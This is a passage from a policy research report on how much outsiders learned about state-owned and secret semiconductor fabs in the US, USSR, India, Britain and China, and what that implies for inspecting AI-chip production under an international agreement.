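Congress was among the first to know. In January 1983 it received a justification on a DD Form 1391, which the military uses to explain a proposed building. That month the White House also circulated the Pentagon's annual construction bill for comment, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Defense draft proposal, to authorize certain constructions at military installations* (1983). Both the draft and US Congress' *Public Law 98-115* (1983), which took effect that October, included $31 million for NSA at Fort Meade.

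Neither document gives the purpose of the money. It was probably for the chip plant, because the law lists no other NSA construction inside the United States that year, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's performance assessment of major facility systems to support semiconductor manufacturing* dates the plant's authorisation to 1983. If so, the published sum was a quarter of the roughly $125 million that the plant and its equipment cost. A reader of the law in 1983 would have learned only that NSA planned to build something at its headquarters.

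Construction brought in more people. The Army Corps of Engineers broke ground in January 1986 and put in the ventilation, the water treatment and the piping for high-purity gases. Partway through, it hired Argonne, an Energy Department laboratory in Illinois, to check that these systems worked properly. NSA began installing the chip-making machines in April 1989.

Argonne's engineers knew what the building was for, and from its water and gas systems they could probably have estimated how many wafers it could process. The laboratory kept two of the three sets of project files in Illinois and wrote a guide to them, whose title includes NSA, Fort Meade and semiconductor manufacturing. The guide probably dates from about 1990, since in it the project's ten-year life ends in 2000. The Energy Department now lists the guide in a public catalogue, but it is unclear when outsiders could first find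 it there.

By then the news had apparently spread through the chip industry. Tim May, a retired Intel physicist, wrote in his July 1994 mailing-list post, *NSA Wafer Fab*, that NSA's contract with National Semiconductor had been "common knowledge since 1989-90". NSA was installing the machines at that time, up to two years before the plant became fully operational. May was writing four or five years later, so the date is approximate, and he did not explain how people had found out. The most likely sources are employees of National Semiconductor and of the companies that supplied the machines, since both groups worked among other chip engineers.

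At this stage, NSA probably treated the plant as sensitive without trying to hide its existence. The agency was certainly secretive, and *Only Sleuths Can Find This Museum* (Ringle, 1994) reported that its Fort Meade buildings had no sign outside until 1989. But an agency determined to hide a fab would hardly have let a contractor put the fab's owner, location and purpose in the title of a technical report.

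From 1993 the agency publicised the plant by exhibiting at technical conferences. It opened its museum that July, though Ringle reports that it did not tell the public. *National Security Agency markets commercial ASICs* (Wirbel, 1997), a trade article that Olsen forwarded to a mailing list, describes a much bolder effort. NSA had appointed its first marketing director for microelectronics and taken a large booth at a conference on radiation effects. It advertised a library of more than 100 ready-made circuit blocks, for features between 0.5 and 1.2 microns. The following year the marketing director gave a conference audience the output figures that Rhea reported.

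GAO auditors toured the plant for their 2005 survey, published the size of its clean room and announced its closure in advance. By 2008 the public could read about the plant online in NSA's museum text. In 2025 Blessing covered it in a few sentences of a policy history, treating it as an ordinary episode in military purchasing.

May's post roughly shows what a well-informed outsider could work out without NSA's help, since he seems not to have seen the agency's sales material. He knew that the plant existed and which company had set it up. He guessed that its technology was between 1 and 1.5 microns, close to the 1 micron at which the plant had started. He thought the clean room was "almost certainly not" class 10, but it was. He also thought that the plant made mostly simple chips, and that NSA would be foolish to make advanced processors there when it could buy code-breaking chips on the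 market. The museum text later stated that the plant supplied chips for NSA's supercomputers. May did not estimate how many chips the plant made.

### Sandia and the commercial plants

Sandia has described its fab in more detail than NSA ever described its own. Sandia National Laboratories' press release *Sandia receives DoD 'trusted foundry' accreditation* announced that the laboratory could make classified chips for outside customers, and gave the process node, the operating voltage and an email address for enquiries. Department of Energy (2022) lists MESA, Sandia's fab complex, alongside the department's supercomputing centres in a table of facilities that could help American chipmakers compete.

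It is harder to establish when outsiders learned of the fab that Sandia completed in 1988. The main accounts of it date from after the Cold War, when Sandia had more reason to look for outside work. One of the earlier accounts, the 1995 audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, mentions that Sandia had supported the Trident missile program and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence project. But that audit was not public for decades.

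Outsiders already knew about the commercial plants. IBM had been making chips in Burlington and East Fishkill for decades when the Defense Department hired it in 2004, so people in the industry knew where the fabs were and roughly what they could do. The government then published a list of the plants it had cleared.

The Department of Defense also published the Trusted Foundry Program's budget. It reported spending $53.0 million on the program in fiscal 2010 and expected to spend $35.5 million in fiscal 2011, and it named NSA as one of the program's users. In its fiscal 2018 budget request, it forecast the program's funding through fiscal 2022. A foreign intelligence service could see years in advance whether the program was likely to grow.

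The government does sometimes withhold a plant's name. A notice from NCMS, an American manufacturing research consortium, describes a Pentagon project to prepare "a specific domestic semiconductor foundry" to make radiation-hardened chips and perhaps become a fully trusted supplier, but it does not name the foundry. The project's early tasks include working out which departments, employees and processes the security rules would affect, so the foundry evidently already has all three and is probably a known commercial plant. If so, the notice conceals the plant's relationship with the government rather than its existence.

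### Designs, customers and quantities

The government kept the chip designs more secret than anything else about the plants. NSA's plant was working on about 150 designs at a time in 1998, but the audits, sales talks and press reports don't describe how any of them worked.

Sandia National Laboratories publicly described what some of its chips did. It explained in its newspaper that, after the Cold War, companies had stopped making some of the chips it needed, so its fab had to make 57 "interpolating time-interval counters" and 57 "signal timing analyzers and generators". These went into the instruments of weapon test assemblies, and the instruments had to be small so that each assembly would resemble a real weapon as closely as possible. Sandia gave the chips' purpose and exact number but nothing about their circuits. It might have been less open about chips for live warheads.

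NSA named a few laboratories that were customers but did not name its intelligence customers, which presumably had the most to hide. Wirbel also identified one company, Mykotronx, as a partner in making encryption chips.

Production quantities are most secret at the plants that would most worry an arms inspector. Sandia's managers have published how many wafers their fab starts and how many chips it delivers, and NSA disclosed its output in 1998, when it wanted customers. But IBM, GlobalFoundries and Intel have not published how many classified wafers they make, although their fabs could make far more chips than Sandia's or NSA's.

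### The audit that took 29 years to appear

The Department of Defense Inspector General completed the audit of NSA's plant in April 1995. The report was unclassified but labeled "For Official Use Only", and the office did not release it until 26 April 2024, in response to a freedom of information request with a 2021 case number. By then the plant had probably been closed for about 17 years.

Even so, much of the report is blacked out. The released version gives the plant's cost, its wafer size, the size and cleanliness of its clean room, and the auditors' conclusion that NSA was not fully using the plant. It omits how many chips NSA needed, how many the plant could make, how much work it had, and how its production process ran. It does include the equivalent figures for smaller military plants. The Navy's fab in San Diego could make about 1,500 wafers a year, and an Army laboratory at Fort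 Monmouth, New Jersey, produced about 100 ASICs a year for research.

The treatment may differ simply because NSA has a legal power that the Army and Navy lack. A 1959 law lets NSA withhold information about its organisation and activities even when the information is unclassified, and the officials cited it for most of the deletions. They also cited a provision that protects intelligence sources and methods. The deletions therefore don't prove that anyone still considered a 1990s production figure dangerous in 2024.

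In the 1990s, NSA's marketing director told Rhea's trade magazine readers that the plant typically started 1,000 wafers a month. The auditors assessed the plant's capacity, a different figure that was blacked out and is still secret. Capacity depended on how much work the mask-making, wafer and assembly shops could each handle. A plant that normally starts 1,000 wafers a month may be able to start 2,000, and the auditors had found unused capacity in 1993 and 1994. An inspector would need the capacity figure to know whether a plant could make undeclared chips.

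### Which routes a covert program could block

The table lists, in date order, the main ways outsiders learned or could have learned about NSA's plant. It counts from January 1991, when the plant became fully operational.

| Route | Earliest date | Timing | What an outsider could learn | Could a state block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published construction law | October 1983 | 7 years before | A sum of money and a location | Easily |
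| Construction | January 1986 | 5 years before | A building with unusual water and gas systems | With difficulty |
| Outside contractors | Between 1986 and 1989 | 2 to 5 years before | The purpose and rough capacity | With difficulty |
| Equipment deliveries | April 1989 | 21 months before | The kind of plant and the age of its technology | With difficulty |
| Talk among engineers | 1989 or 1990 | Up to 2 years before | That the plant existed, and who equipped it | With difficulty |
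| Marketing | 1993 | 2 years after | The technology and, later, the output | Easily |
| GAO's public survey | March 2005 | 14 years after | The clean room, upgrade cost and planned closure | Easily |

This timing is encouraging for inspectors. The sources of information that are hard to block all appeared before NSA's plant was running, while there was still time to object. A state could cancel its trade exhibits and keep auditors out, but those sources appeared only after the plant was running. Without the marketing and the audits, outsiders would have missed most of the detail about the plant, but the industry would probably still have known it existed.

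However, most of the early dates in the table only show when outsiders could have discovered the plant. Of the early routes, only talk among engineers apparently did reveal it to people outside the project. No account of the plant describes an outsider who identified it from the building site or the machine orders.

**Budgets** are easy to censor. The 1983 law includes two sums for NSA, $21.6 million and $25.2 million, at overseas sites named only as "Classified Location". Office of Management and Budget papers show that the January draft also included two classified Air Force sites inside the United States, which the final law omits. NSA's *Military Construction, Defense-Wide, FY 2010 Budget Estimates* lists $6 million with both the place and the purpose withheld. NSA still publishes its larger projects, such as the $455 million it requested for one headquarters building in its *FY 2026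 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025). A state that planned to break an agreement would not publish the entry, and many states publish no such list.

Construction is much harder to conceal, but a state can disguise it. Fort Meade suited a fab that needed to attract little attention because it was already a guarded army base with a secretive agency on it. One more windowless building would not have surprised anyone looking at a satellite photograph. The equipment for treating waste water and supplying gas would have been more revealing, but only to an analyst who knew to look for it.

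During their audit, the Inspector General's auditors received a congressional inquiry about NSA's **equipment purchases** for the plant. They questioned staff at Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers, and concluded that the purchases had complied with Pentagon buying rules. The released text omits what prompted the inquiry. The inquiry shows that people outside the agency knew about the purchases, but it came at least two years after the plant was fully running, so it is not an example of an early warning.

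The NSA's purchasing also suggests a way around supplier checks. National Semiconductor equipped the NSA's plant, and a chipmaker with several fabs can order machines for one more without seeming unusual. This cover is harder to maintain when the supplier's engineers arrive to install a machine at a military base. A state with its own chip companies could use them as cover for buying machines, so inspectors would have to check where each machine ended up.

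Staffing may be the hardest part of keeping a fab secret. A fab needs people trained at other fabs, and their former colleagues notice where they go. A LinkedIn profile can reveal a move, as one did at Intel. A state can forbid its engineers to post their employment history or travel abroad, but if dozens of lithography specialists disappeared from the industry at once, their absence would also be a clue.

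### The trouble with arguing from known plants

The American plants are not a fair test of whether a state can hide a fab, because their owners wanted people to know about them. NSA needed customers to fill its idle machines, Sandia was looking for outside work, and accredited companies wanted orders. One agency had a trade booth. No treaty banned the plants, so the United States also had little to gain from hiding them. The fact that they became well known is no evidence that a state trying hard to hide a fab would fail.

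NSA has kept its plant's capacity secret for more than 30 years, but it never had to hide it from foreign inspectors, so this record doesn't show that it could have.

The audits, budgets and press reports on these fabs do not include an American production fab that the government concealed and admitted to only years later. But they were not meant to uncover hidden fabs, and one that stayed secret would not appear in them. GAO toured every facility on the Defense Department's own list of those that could make or prototype chips. If the department had been running a secret fab, GAO would probably not have heard of it.

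The site that came closest to being hidden was a second NSA facility, the Microelectronics Research Laboratory. In 1994 the Department of Defense Inspector General described it as a place for research on chip design and processing. Wirbel could report only that it was at "an undisclosed Maryland location" in 1997, but Rhea wrote the next year that it was at NSA's Fort Meade facility. According to Rhea, the laboratory was working on features as small as 0.25 micron, half the size of the smallest features the production plant then made.

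GAO's survey of eight American chip facilities lists only one for NSA, the production plant. NSA's research laboratory may have closed or changed by then, or GAO may not have counted it separately. NSA kept the laboratory's address out of the trade press for a time, but the laboratory was not a covert fab, since it did research and NSA had told the press about its work.

The lack of a known hidden fab is more reassuring the more likely such a fab was to be exposed. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that the United States once ran one. If a hidden fab would have had a 90% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of a known case should lower the analyst's estimate to about 1%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. The American plants can't be used to estimate the chance of exposure, because nobody seriously tried to hide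 them.

There are better reasons to doubt that NSA had a secret production fab in the early 1990s. The plant it had was partly idle, and a decade later the agency could not afford to modernise it. A second plant would have needed more machines and more engineers, who were scarce, for work that the first had room to do. But these reasons depend on what NSA needed, so they would not apply to a state that had promised other countries it would stop making AI chips and wanted to continue making them.

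## State chip plants in other countries, including concealed ones

Outsiders knew that the American plants existed, and the ones the government owned were small and less advanced than commercial fabs. India and Britain have similar plants. The Soviet Union had a much larger state industry, centred on a closed city, and China has recently tried to hide a lithography laboratory and the real owner of several modern fabs. The Soviet and Chinese cases are better tests of what a state can conceal.

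### What the CIA knew about Soviet chips

The Soviet state owned all the country's chip plants. Their main centre was Zelenograd, a town near Moscow where the government began to concentrate microelectronics in the 1960s. A commentary in Asia Times describes Zelenograd as a closed city doing classified work, so American analysts could not visit freely. Declassified CIA reports show some of what those analysts learned, and are the best available evidence of what foreign intelligence can learn about chip-making in a closed country.

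The CIA was studying Soviet electronics before the chip existed, and produced the 57-page *The Electronics Industry in the USSR* in 1955. In a later paper, CIA analysts compared the size of the Soviet and American industries in 1965 and 1970, and estimated the value of the electronics in new Soviet military programs.

The CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* estimated that in 1972 the Soviet Union made 45 million monolithic chips, which have their whole circuit on one piece of silicon, and 40 million hybrid chips, which combine separate components on a small base. Eastern Europe may have made 2 million to 3 million of each. Most of the monolithic chips were simple, with at most about a dozen logic gates, and belonged to circuit families that American companies had introduced in the early 1960s.

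The 45 million working chips would have needed only about 500 square metres of wafers if each monolithic chip was about 1.5 mm on each side and one in five worked, both plausible figures for the time. That is the area of roughly 7,000 of today's 300-mm wafers, somewhat more than twice Fort Meade's yearly production in 1998.

The estimate's accuracy is unclear because Soviet factory records are not readily available for comparison. Even an accurate national total would have been little help in finding a hidden plant. A factory making a million chips a year would have changed the Soviet figure by only about 2%, and the analysts could not tell whether all of Eastern Europe made 2 million or 3 million.

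Analysts could be more specific about countries that bought their machines abroad. The CIA expected the fastest progress in Poland, which was finishing the installation of French equipment and had just started to make chips in small quantities. The French supplier knew what it had sold and when, so it was a possible source of information for Western governments, which had no such source for Soviet-made machines.

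The agency was more reliable on the quality of Soviet technology. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret assessment subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up", partly attributed the Soviet lag in computers to a lag in microelectronics. The CIA analysts blamed poor customer support, among other things, and thought the entrenched bureaucracy would have difficulty correcting the problems. The Soviet Union had still not caught up when it broke up six years later.

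A plant's technology is easier to judge than the quantity it produces because an engineer can take apart a single chip and see how finely the plant prints its circuits. Soviet copying also made the technology easier to judge, since a plant that copies foreign chips will usually be behind the companies it copies. Asia Times gives the example of the "Texas chip", an American circuit for aircraft radars and other equipment, which Zelenograd copied. By Russian accounts, Zelenograd's products were close to the world standard in its first years and fell behind later.

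In a report that probably dates from around 1970, the CIA described a Soviet campaign to acquire Western equipment for mass-producing chips, and judged that export controls had so far kept the technology out of Soviet hands. In 1981 France gave the United States documents from a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, which revealed that Soviet agents had been collecting Western technology, including semiconductors, on a large scale. American intelligence had noticed the campaign a decade earlier but apparently didn't realise until then how well it was working.

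### India's fab at Mohali

India's government makes chips at the Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, Punjab. The laboratory belongs to the Ministry of Electronics and IT and has designed and made chips since 1983, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. Its fab makes 180 nm chips on eight-inch wafers, mainly for space, defence and medical equipment.

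Machinist's *SCL issues tender for Rs 4000 crore semiconductor facility upgrade* (2025) gives the capacity of India's SCL fab as 700 wafer starts a month, equal in area to about 310 300-mm wafers. Fort Meade typically started the equivalent of 250 a month. American officials still redact Fort Meade's capacity, but the Indian figure appeared in the trade press because the government was seeking contractors.

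India wants to replace worn-out machines at its Semi-Conductor Laboratory and raise the plant's capacity to 1,500 wafer starts a month. It also wants a company to supply three more production technologies, including one for radio chips, and to maintain the equipment for up to eight years. India's embassy in Paris posted the laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Augmentation & Enhancement of Existing 8-inch Fab* on its website, presumably to attract European bidders. Outlook Business named the Israeli foundry Tower as a contender. A foreign contractor planning an upgrade has to know which machines a plant has and how well they work, so India evidently doesn't regard this information as very sensitive.

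DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test* puts the cost of the upgrade at 45 billion rupees ($505 million). Spread over five years at full capacity, that would add about $12,600 per 300-mm-equivalent wafer, compared with more than $110,000 for the upgrade that NSA rejected. India's upgrade is much cheaper mainly because the fab will keep making older types of chip.

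Ministers promised to spend 45 billion rupees over three years modernising India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali and ruled out privatising it (The Tribune, *Centre to spend Rs 4,500 crore to modernise Mohali's Semi-Conductor Laboratory*). The 2026–27 budget set aside 9 billion rupees, a fifth of the total (Projects Today, *Centre earmarks Rs 900-cr for Mohali's Semiconductor Laboratory modernisation*, 2026), so the modernisation was still at an early stage in 2026.

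The plant has had problems similar to Sandia's. Its old machines often need repairs. In *Regarding need for financial audit and modernization of Semi Conductor Laboratory*, a statement to the Indian parliament, MP Tewari complained of decades of losses and repeated delays to the upgrade. A fire gutted the plant in 1989, and Tewari also complained that nobody had published a full audit of the losses, damage and recovery. The press reports on the upgrade don't explain how the laboratory vets its staff.

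### Britain's fab at Newton Aycliffe

The British Ministry of Defence bought a chip plant in Newton Aycliffe, County Durham, from the American company Coherent in September 2024 and renamed it Octric Semiconductors UK. According to Northern Financial Review's *UK's MoD acquires Co. Durham semiconductor plant* (2024), the ministry called it Britain's only secure facility able to make gallium arsenide chips, whose uses include fighter jets. The defence secretary visited the plant for the announcement.

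The purchase rescued the plant, which had lost Apple as a customer and was at risk of closing, as Silicon UK's *Government Nationalises One Of UK's Last Semiconductor Factories* reported. The plant had most recently made lasers for 3D sensing, according to Electro Optics' *MoD-backed Octric invests up to £200m to up capacity at Newton Aycliffe*.

Silicon UK reported a price of about £20 million for the 310,000-square-foot site, while Compound Semiconductor's *MoD to put £200m into UK compound semi fab* later gave £27 million. Either is far less than the cost of building a fab. A state that wanted a plant quickly could likewise look for a failing one, but former employees, customers and suppliers would know where it was.

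Compound Semiconductor says the £200 million is on top of the purchase price, but Clarke reports in *UK's Octric Semiconductor to get £200 million boost* that it includes the purchase and covers ten years. Clarke's account is more specific and implies an average of about £20 million ($25 million) a year, half of MESA's base funding in 2015. The government is also open to sharing ownership with other investors, which would make it harder to keep the plant's output secret.

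The money will help Octric make gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips for radars, other military systems and power electronics. AI processors are made of silicon, so the plant couldn't make them without a new production line. The accounts of the purchase and the investment don't include the plant's wafer output or clearance rules, and its progress in 2026 is unclear.

### China's hidden projects

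Unlike India and Britain, China had reason to hide its chip projects, because the United States and its allies were trying to stop it from getting the necessary machines. The table covers three efforts that China or its companies kept quiet about.

| Project | When it began | When the public learned of it | What first exposed it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography laboratory in Shenzhen | Unclear; recruitment of experts from abroad began in 2019 | December 2025 | People with inside knowledge | How well the machine works |
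| Fabs linked to Huawei | 2022 | August 2023, with a hint in December 2022 | A trade association's warning | How many wafers they make |
| Aishengna, a maker of older-generation lithography machines | August 2023 | July 2026 | An anonymous source | How many machines it has delivered |

The dates show when the public found out. Foreign intelligence services may have known earlier, just as the CIA knew much more about Soviet chip-making than it published at the time.

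### The laboratory where staff used false names

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. They finished it early that year, so it stayed out of the press for most of a year. The preparations probably stayed secret for longer. Two employees of ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, said that recruiters from the Chinese electronics company Huawei had approached them since at least 2020.

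The government ran the project, and Huawei coordinated a group of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. The team that built the prototype included former ASML staff, some of them recently retired. One recruit received an identity card with a false name and found former colleagues inside also using aliases. Managers told staff that nobody outside could know what they were building or even that they were there.

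Employees in Huawei's semiconductor teams often slept on site and could not go home during the working week. Teams with more sensitive tasks had limited access to phones, and managers kept teams apart so that they didn't know what the others were doing. These rules were much stricter than those at the American plants, where staff needed clearances but could go home and say where they worked.

Nevertheless, two people who knew about the project described it to Reuters, and others confirmed parts of their account, including the false identity cards. Isolating the teams probably limited what each person could reveal, but enough people knew the overall purpose for it to become public.

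Outsiders also had clues in public documents. A former head of light-source technology at ASML had joined a Shanghai institute, where his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. In March 2025 another institute advertised uncapped salaries for lithography researchers. Dutch intelligence warned the following month that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies. None of this revealed the Shenzhen machine, but a careful analyst would have learned from it that China was working hard on EUV and who some of the experts were.

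The team's purchases are more worrying for anyone trying to track chip-making equipment. Reuters' sources said the project took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the controls on its new machines worked, but they did not cover all the parts of old ones.

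A laboratory prototype is far from a hidden fab. The machine produced EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A fab would also need machines for every other step of chipmaking and a full production staff. Unlike a fab, a laboratory can stop for months while engineers fix a mirror, and it ships no products that outsiders could count.

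The exposure is encouraging for inspectors because it came at least two years before the Chinese government expected any chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) cited a China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, referring to the leak of ASML's know-how. It was also an intelligence failure if the Dutch and American governments didn't know about the prototype before the press did, but they have little reason to disclose what they knew.

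### From secrecy to publicity

In 2026 China became more open about this work. In May, state television showed Huawei's chip laboratory in Shanghai for the first time, two days before President Trump was due in Beijing. According to The Next Web's *Beijing put Huawei's secret chip lab on national TV* (2026), analysts already knew the laboratory existed, and the broadcast did not reveal what the laboratory was developing. In October, WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, had confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography.

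That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, was also promoting a prototype EUV light source that it planned to sell within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed two South Korean professors about such announcements. Ahn Jin-ho thought China might be trying to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon pointed to the need to show results and attract funding.

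This publicity, like NSA's booth at trade shows, doesn't show what a state could hide if it wanted secrecy. The exposure of the Shenzhen laboratory is better evidence, because the people running it were trying to keep it secret.

According to Jo, experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, while Reuters' sources expected one much sooner. Some of the difference may come from the two groups having different kinds of machine in mind. A commercial machine has to print wafers quickly and reliably at a price chipmakers will pay. A state that wanted a few thousand advanced wafers could accept a slow machine that often broke down, so it might have useful production well before China had a machine that could compete with ASML's.

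### The fabs linked to Huawei

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. American exporters need a licence to sell to companies on the list, which made it hard for Huawei to buy chips or chipmaking machines. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned in August 2023 that Huawei was building a secret network of fabs under other names. Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network* reports the association's claims that Huawei had started making chips in 2022, had bought at least two plants and was building three more, with about $30 billion in government support.

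American officials had already put one company in the network, the Shenzhen chipmaker PXW, on the Entity List in December 2022 because of a risk that it would pass goods to another listed company. The network as a whole was therefore secret from the public for about a year and a half at most, and one part of it for less than a year.

Huawei was not named as the owner of these plants. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a US congressional committee on competition with China's Communist Party, called the network "clandestine" in a letter to the Commerce Department. It reported that an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen controlled PXW and the memory-chip company SwaySure, and apparently a third company, Pengxinxu. Former Huawei executives ran SwaySure.

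In December 2024, about 16 months after the trade association's public warning, the American government added SwaySure, Pengxinxu and another chipmaker, SiEn, to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) cited the risk that they would contribute to Huawei's chip-making. The House committee had complained in October that Huawei was stockpiling machines while the government negotiated with its allies. Finding the plants quickly did not stop them from getting equipment, and an AI agreement could have the same problem if its members argued for a year about each suspicious site.

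### What satellites and sales records revealed

Satellite images obtained by the Financial Times showed three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, that had been under construction since 2022, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* describes them as having "the same distinctive style". The Financial Times attributed one plant to Huawei, one to SwaySure and one to SiCarrier, a maker of chip-making machines.

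Satellite images could not establish who operated the plants. DIGITIMES reported in May 2025 that sources thought the plant attributed to Huawei was probably one of SwaySure's. It counted nine fabs belonging to three other companies or groups, including five belonging to SiEn, and cited another analysis of satellite images that attributed three fabs to SwaySure. By July 2026, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) put the number of fabs under Huawei's effective control at 11 or more. Huawei denies that the network exists.

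The higher counts may partly reflect new construction. In July 2026, for example, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described plans by Huawei, SwaySure and the Chinese government for another memory plant in Shenzhen. Part of the increase probably also comes from analysts using different definitions, since a company can have its own managers and still depend on Huawei for money and orders.

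Sales of machines gave a better idea of the network's size. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that it would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chip-making machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A later SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, gave a total of more than $9 billion, including machines that Huawei bought to copy. The writers wanted tighter export controls, so they had some reason to stress the network's growth, but a handful of companies make most of the machines, so purchases this large are hard to miss.

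*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, later confirmed how much toolmakers know about their customers. Investigators asked the five leading toolmakers, which have 80% to 85% of the world market, for their sales records. China bought $38 billion of machines and services from them in 2024. The records suggested that the American company Lam Research had shifted some sales from restricted Chinese companies to substitutes that were not yet restricted. The committee did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

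The network exploited a weakness in the American controls, which mostly applied to named companies. Patel and colleagues found that an unlisted company, Pengjin, was building a fab across the street from PXW and could import machines that PXW could not. In another case, an overhead track carried wafers between two buildings of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The building that made advanced chips was on the list, but the other could still import machines because it was supposed to make only older types.

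Inspectors under an AI agreement would need to watch for similar tricks. If they examined only the building a state had declared as an AI-chip fab, its operators could send wafers next door for a few steps and bring them back. Patel and colleagues recommend treating all Chinese fabs as interchangeable, because they assume nobody can control where a machine goes once it is in the country. Under that approach, inspectors would have to count machines and wafers across a whole site, and probably across every fab in the country.

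### Why a hidden owner is easier than a hidden fab

Huawei's alleged network is closer to a covert fab than anything in the American record, because it includes production plants and people who tried to mislead foreign governments. But those people mainly hid who controlled the plants. The companies had names, addresses and large buildings, and they bought machines from well-known suppliers.

Hiding the owner helped because the American rules depended on who the buyer was. It would help much less under an agreement that required a state to declare every fab. Inspectors would count the chips from a SwaySure plant whether SwaySure or Huawei controlled it. A violator would have to make the plant look like something other than a fab, or persuade inspectors that it made only harmless chips. The second is more plausible, since a legitimate fab for older chips would need many of the same machines.

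Outsiders know least about the network's output. Accounts of the network include estimates of its spending and the number of buildings, but not of how many wafers it starts or how many good chips it produces. Machine purchases give only a rough upper limit on output, because a new plant may have idle machines or a low yield, and Huawei took some machines apart.

More is known about the chips that Huawei sells. A phone it launched in September 2023 contained a chip made in China on a 7 nm process (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). Anyone could buy the phone and examine the chip. The Next Web reports that Huawei was aiming for 1.6 million dies, the separate pieces of silicon in a chip package, for its Ascend AI chips in 2026. The number of finished chips would be lower, because some AI chips contain more than one die. SMIC made the main Ascend models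 that The Next Web describes, so the target reveals little about the other fabs. A violator would not sell its chips to the public, so inspectors would lack the kind of evidence that helped analysts judge Soviet and Chinese technology.

### Chinese machines and the limits of watching suppliers

Foreign toolmakers' sales records will become less useful for finding concealed plants if China makes more of its own chipmaking machines. DIGITIMES reported that one of SwaySure's fabs was said to use only machines from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker. If that is correct, those records would not reveal the fab.

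Lithography machines have been the hardest to replace. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Potkin, July 2026) reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun to produce deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These are a generation older than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, but chipmakers can use them to make advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, as SMIC did for Huawei's 7 nm chips.

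Aishengna had escaped public notice for nearly three years. It had no website and had published nothing about its work, although company records listed its two state-owned shareholders and its capital of 7 billion yuan ($1 billion). It also shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography company that the American government had put on the Entity List in December 2024. This public information was enough to raise suspicion if someone knew where to look, but the company's identity became known only after production had begun. That makes the case worse for inspectors than that of the Shenzhen laboratory, whose machine was years from making chips when the press reported it.

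The machines are still few and unproven. The Information, a technology news site, reported plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin cites bank analysts who warned that a fab needs machines that stay accurate over thousands of wafers. Ahn told Jo that China had announced an earlier DUV machine some years before, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production.

China's supply chain also remains partly foreign. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report that the DUV machine developed with Yuliangsheng's help uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Huawei and SMIC were testing the machine on production lines. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably came from second-hand machines or through intermediaries. As long as Chinese companies need foreign parts, inspectors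 can learn something by tracking them, though a lens is easier to smuggle than a complete lithography machine.

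## What the same output would mean for AI chips

MESA and the NSA's plant made very few wafers, and whether that output could have mattered to AI depends on the process. The same number of wafers would have yielded thousands or tens of thousands of NVIDIA H100s a year on a process as modern as the one used for that chip. With the plants' actual processes, a year's output would have contained as many transistors as somewhere between three and a hundred H100s.

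### The same wafers on a modern process

The estimate is a simple multiplication:

good chips per year = wafers per year × whole chips per wafer × yield

Sanchez and Molley put MESA's production at 1,000 six-inch wafers a year. Rhea reported 1,000 a month as typical at Fort Meade, which would be 12,000 a year if the plant kept up that pace. These annual totals equal the area of 250 and 3,000 of today's 300-mm wafers.

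NVIDIA gives the H100's area as 814 square millimetres. Only about 60 whole chips of that size fit on a 300-mm wafer. The usable part of the wafer has the area of about 83 chips, but some of it is wasted at the edge because the chips are rectangular and the wafer is round.

The 50% yield is an assumption. The research group Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating AI chip production gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for advanced processes, with large chips at the lower end. The H100 is close to the largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. NVIDIA uses only 132 of the chip's 144 processing blocks, so it can still sell a chip with a flaw in one of them. A secret plant could do the same, but it would have much less manufacturing experience than NVIDIA's supplier, TSMC.

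- MESA: 250 × 60 × 0.5 = 7,500 H100s a year
- Fort Meade: 3,000 × 60 × 0.5 = 90,000 H100s a year

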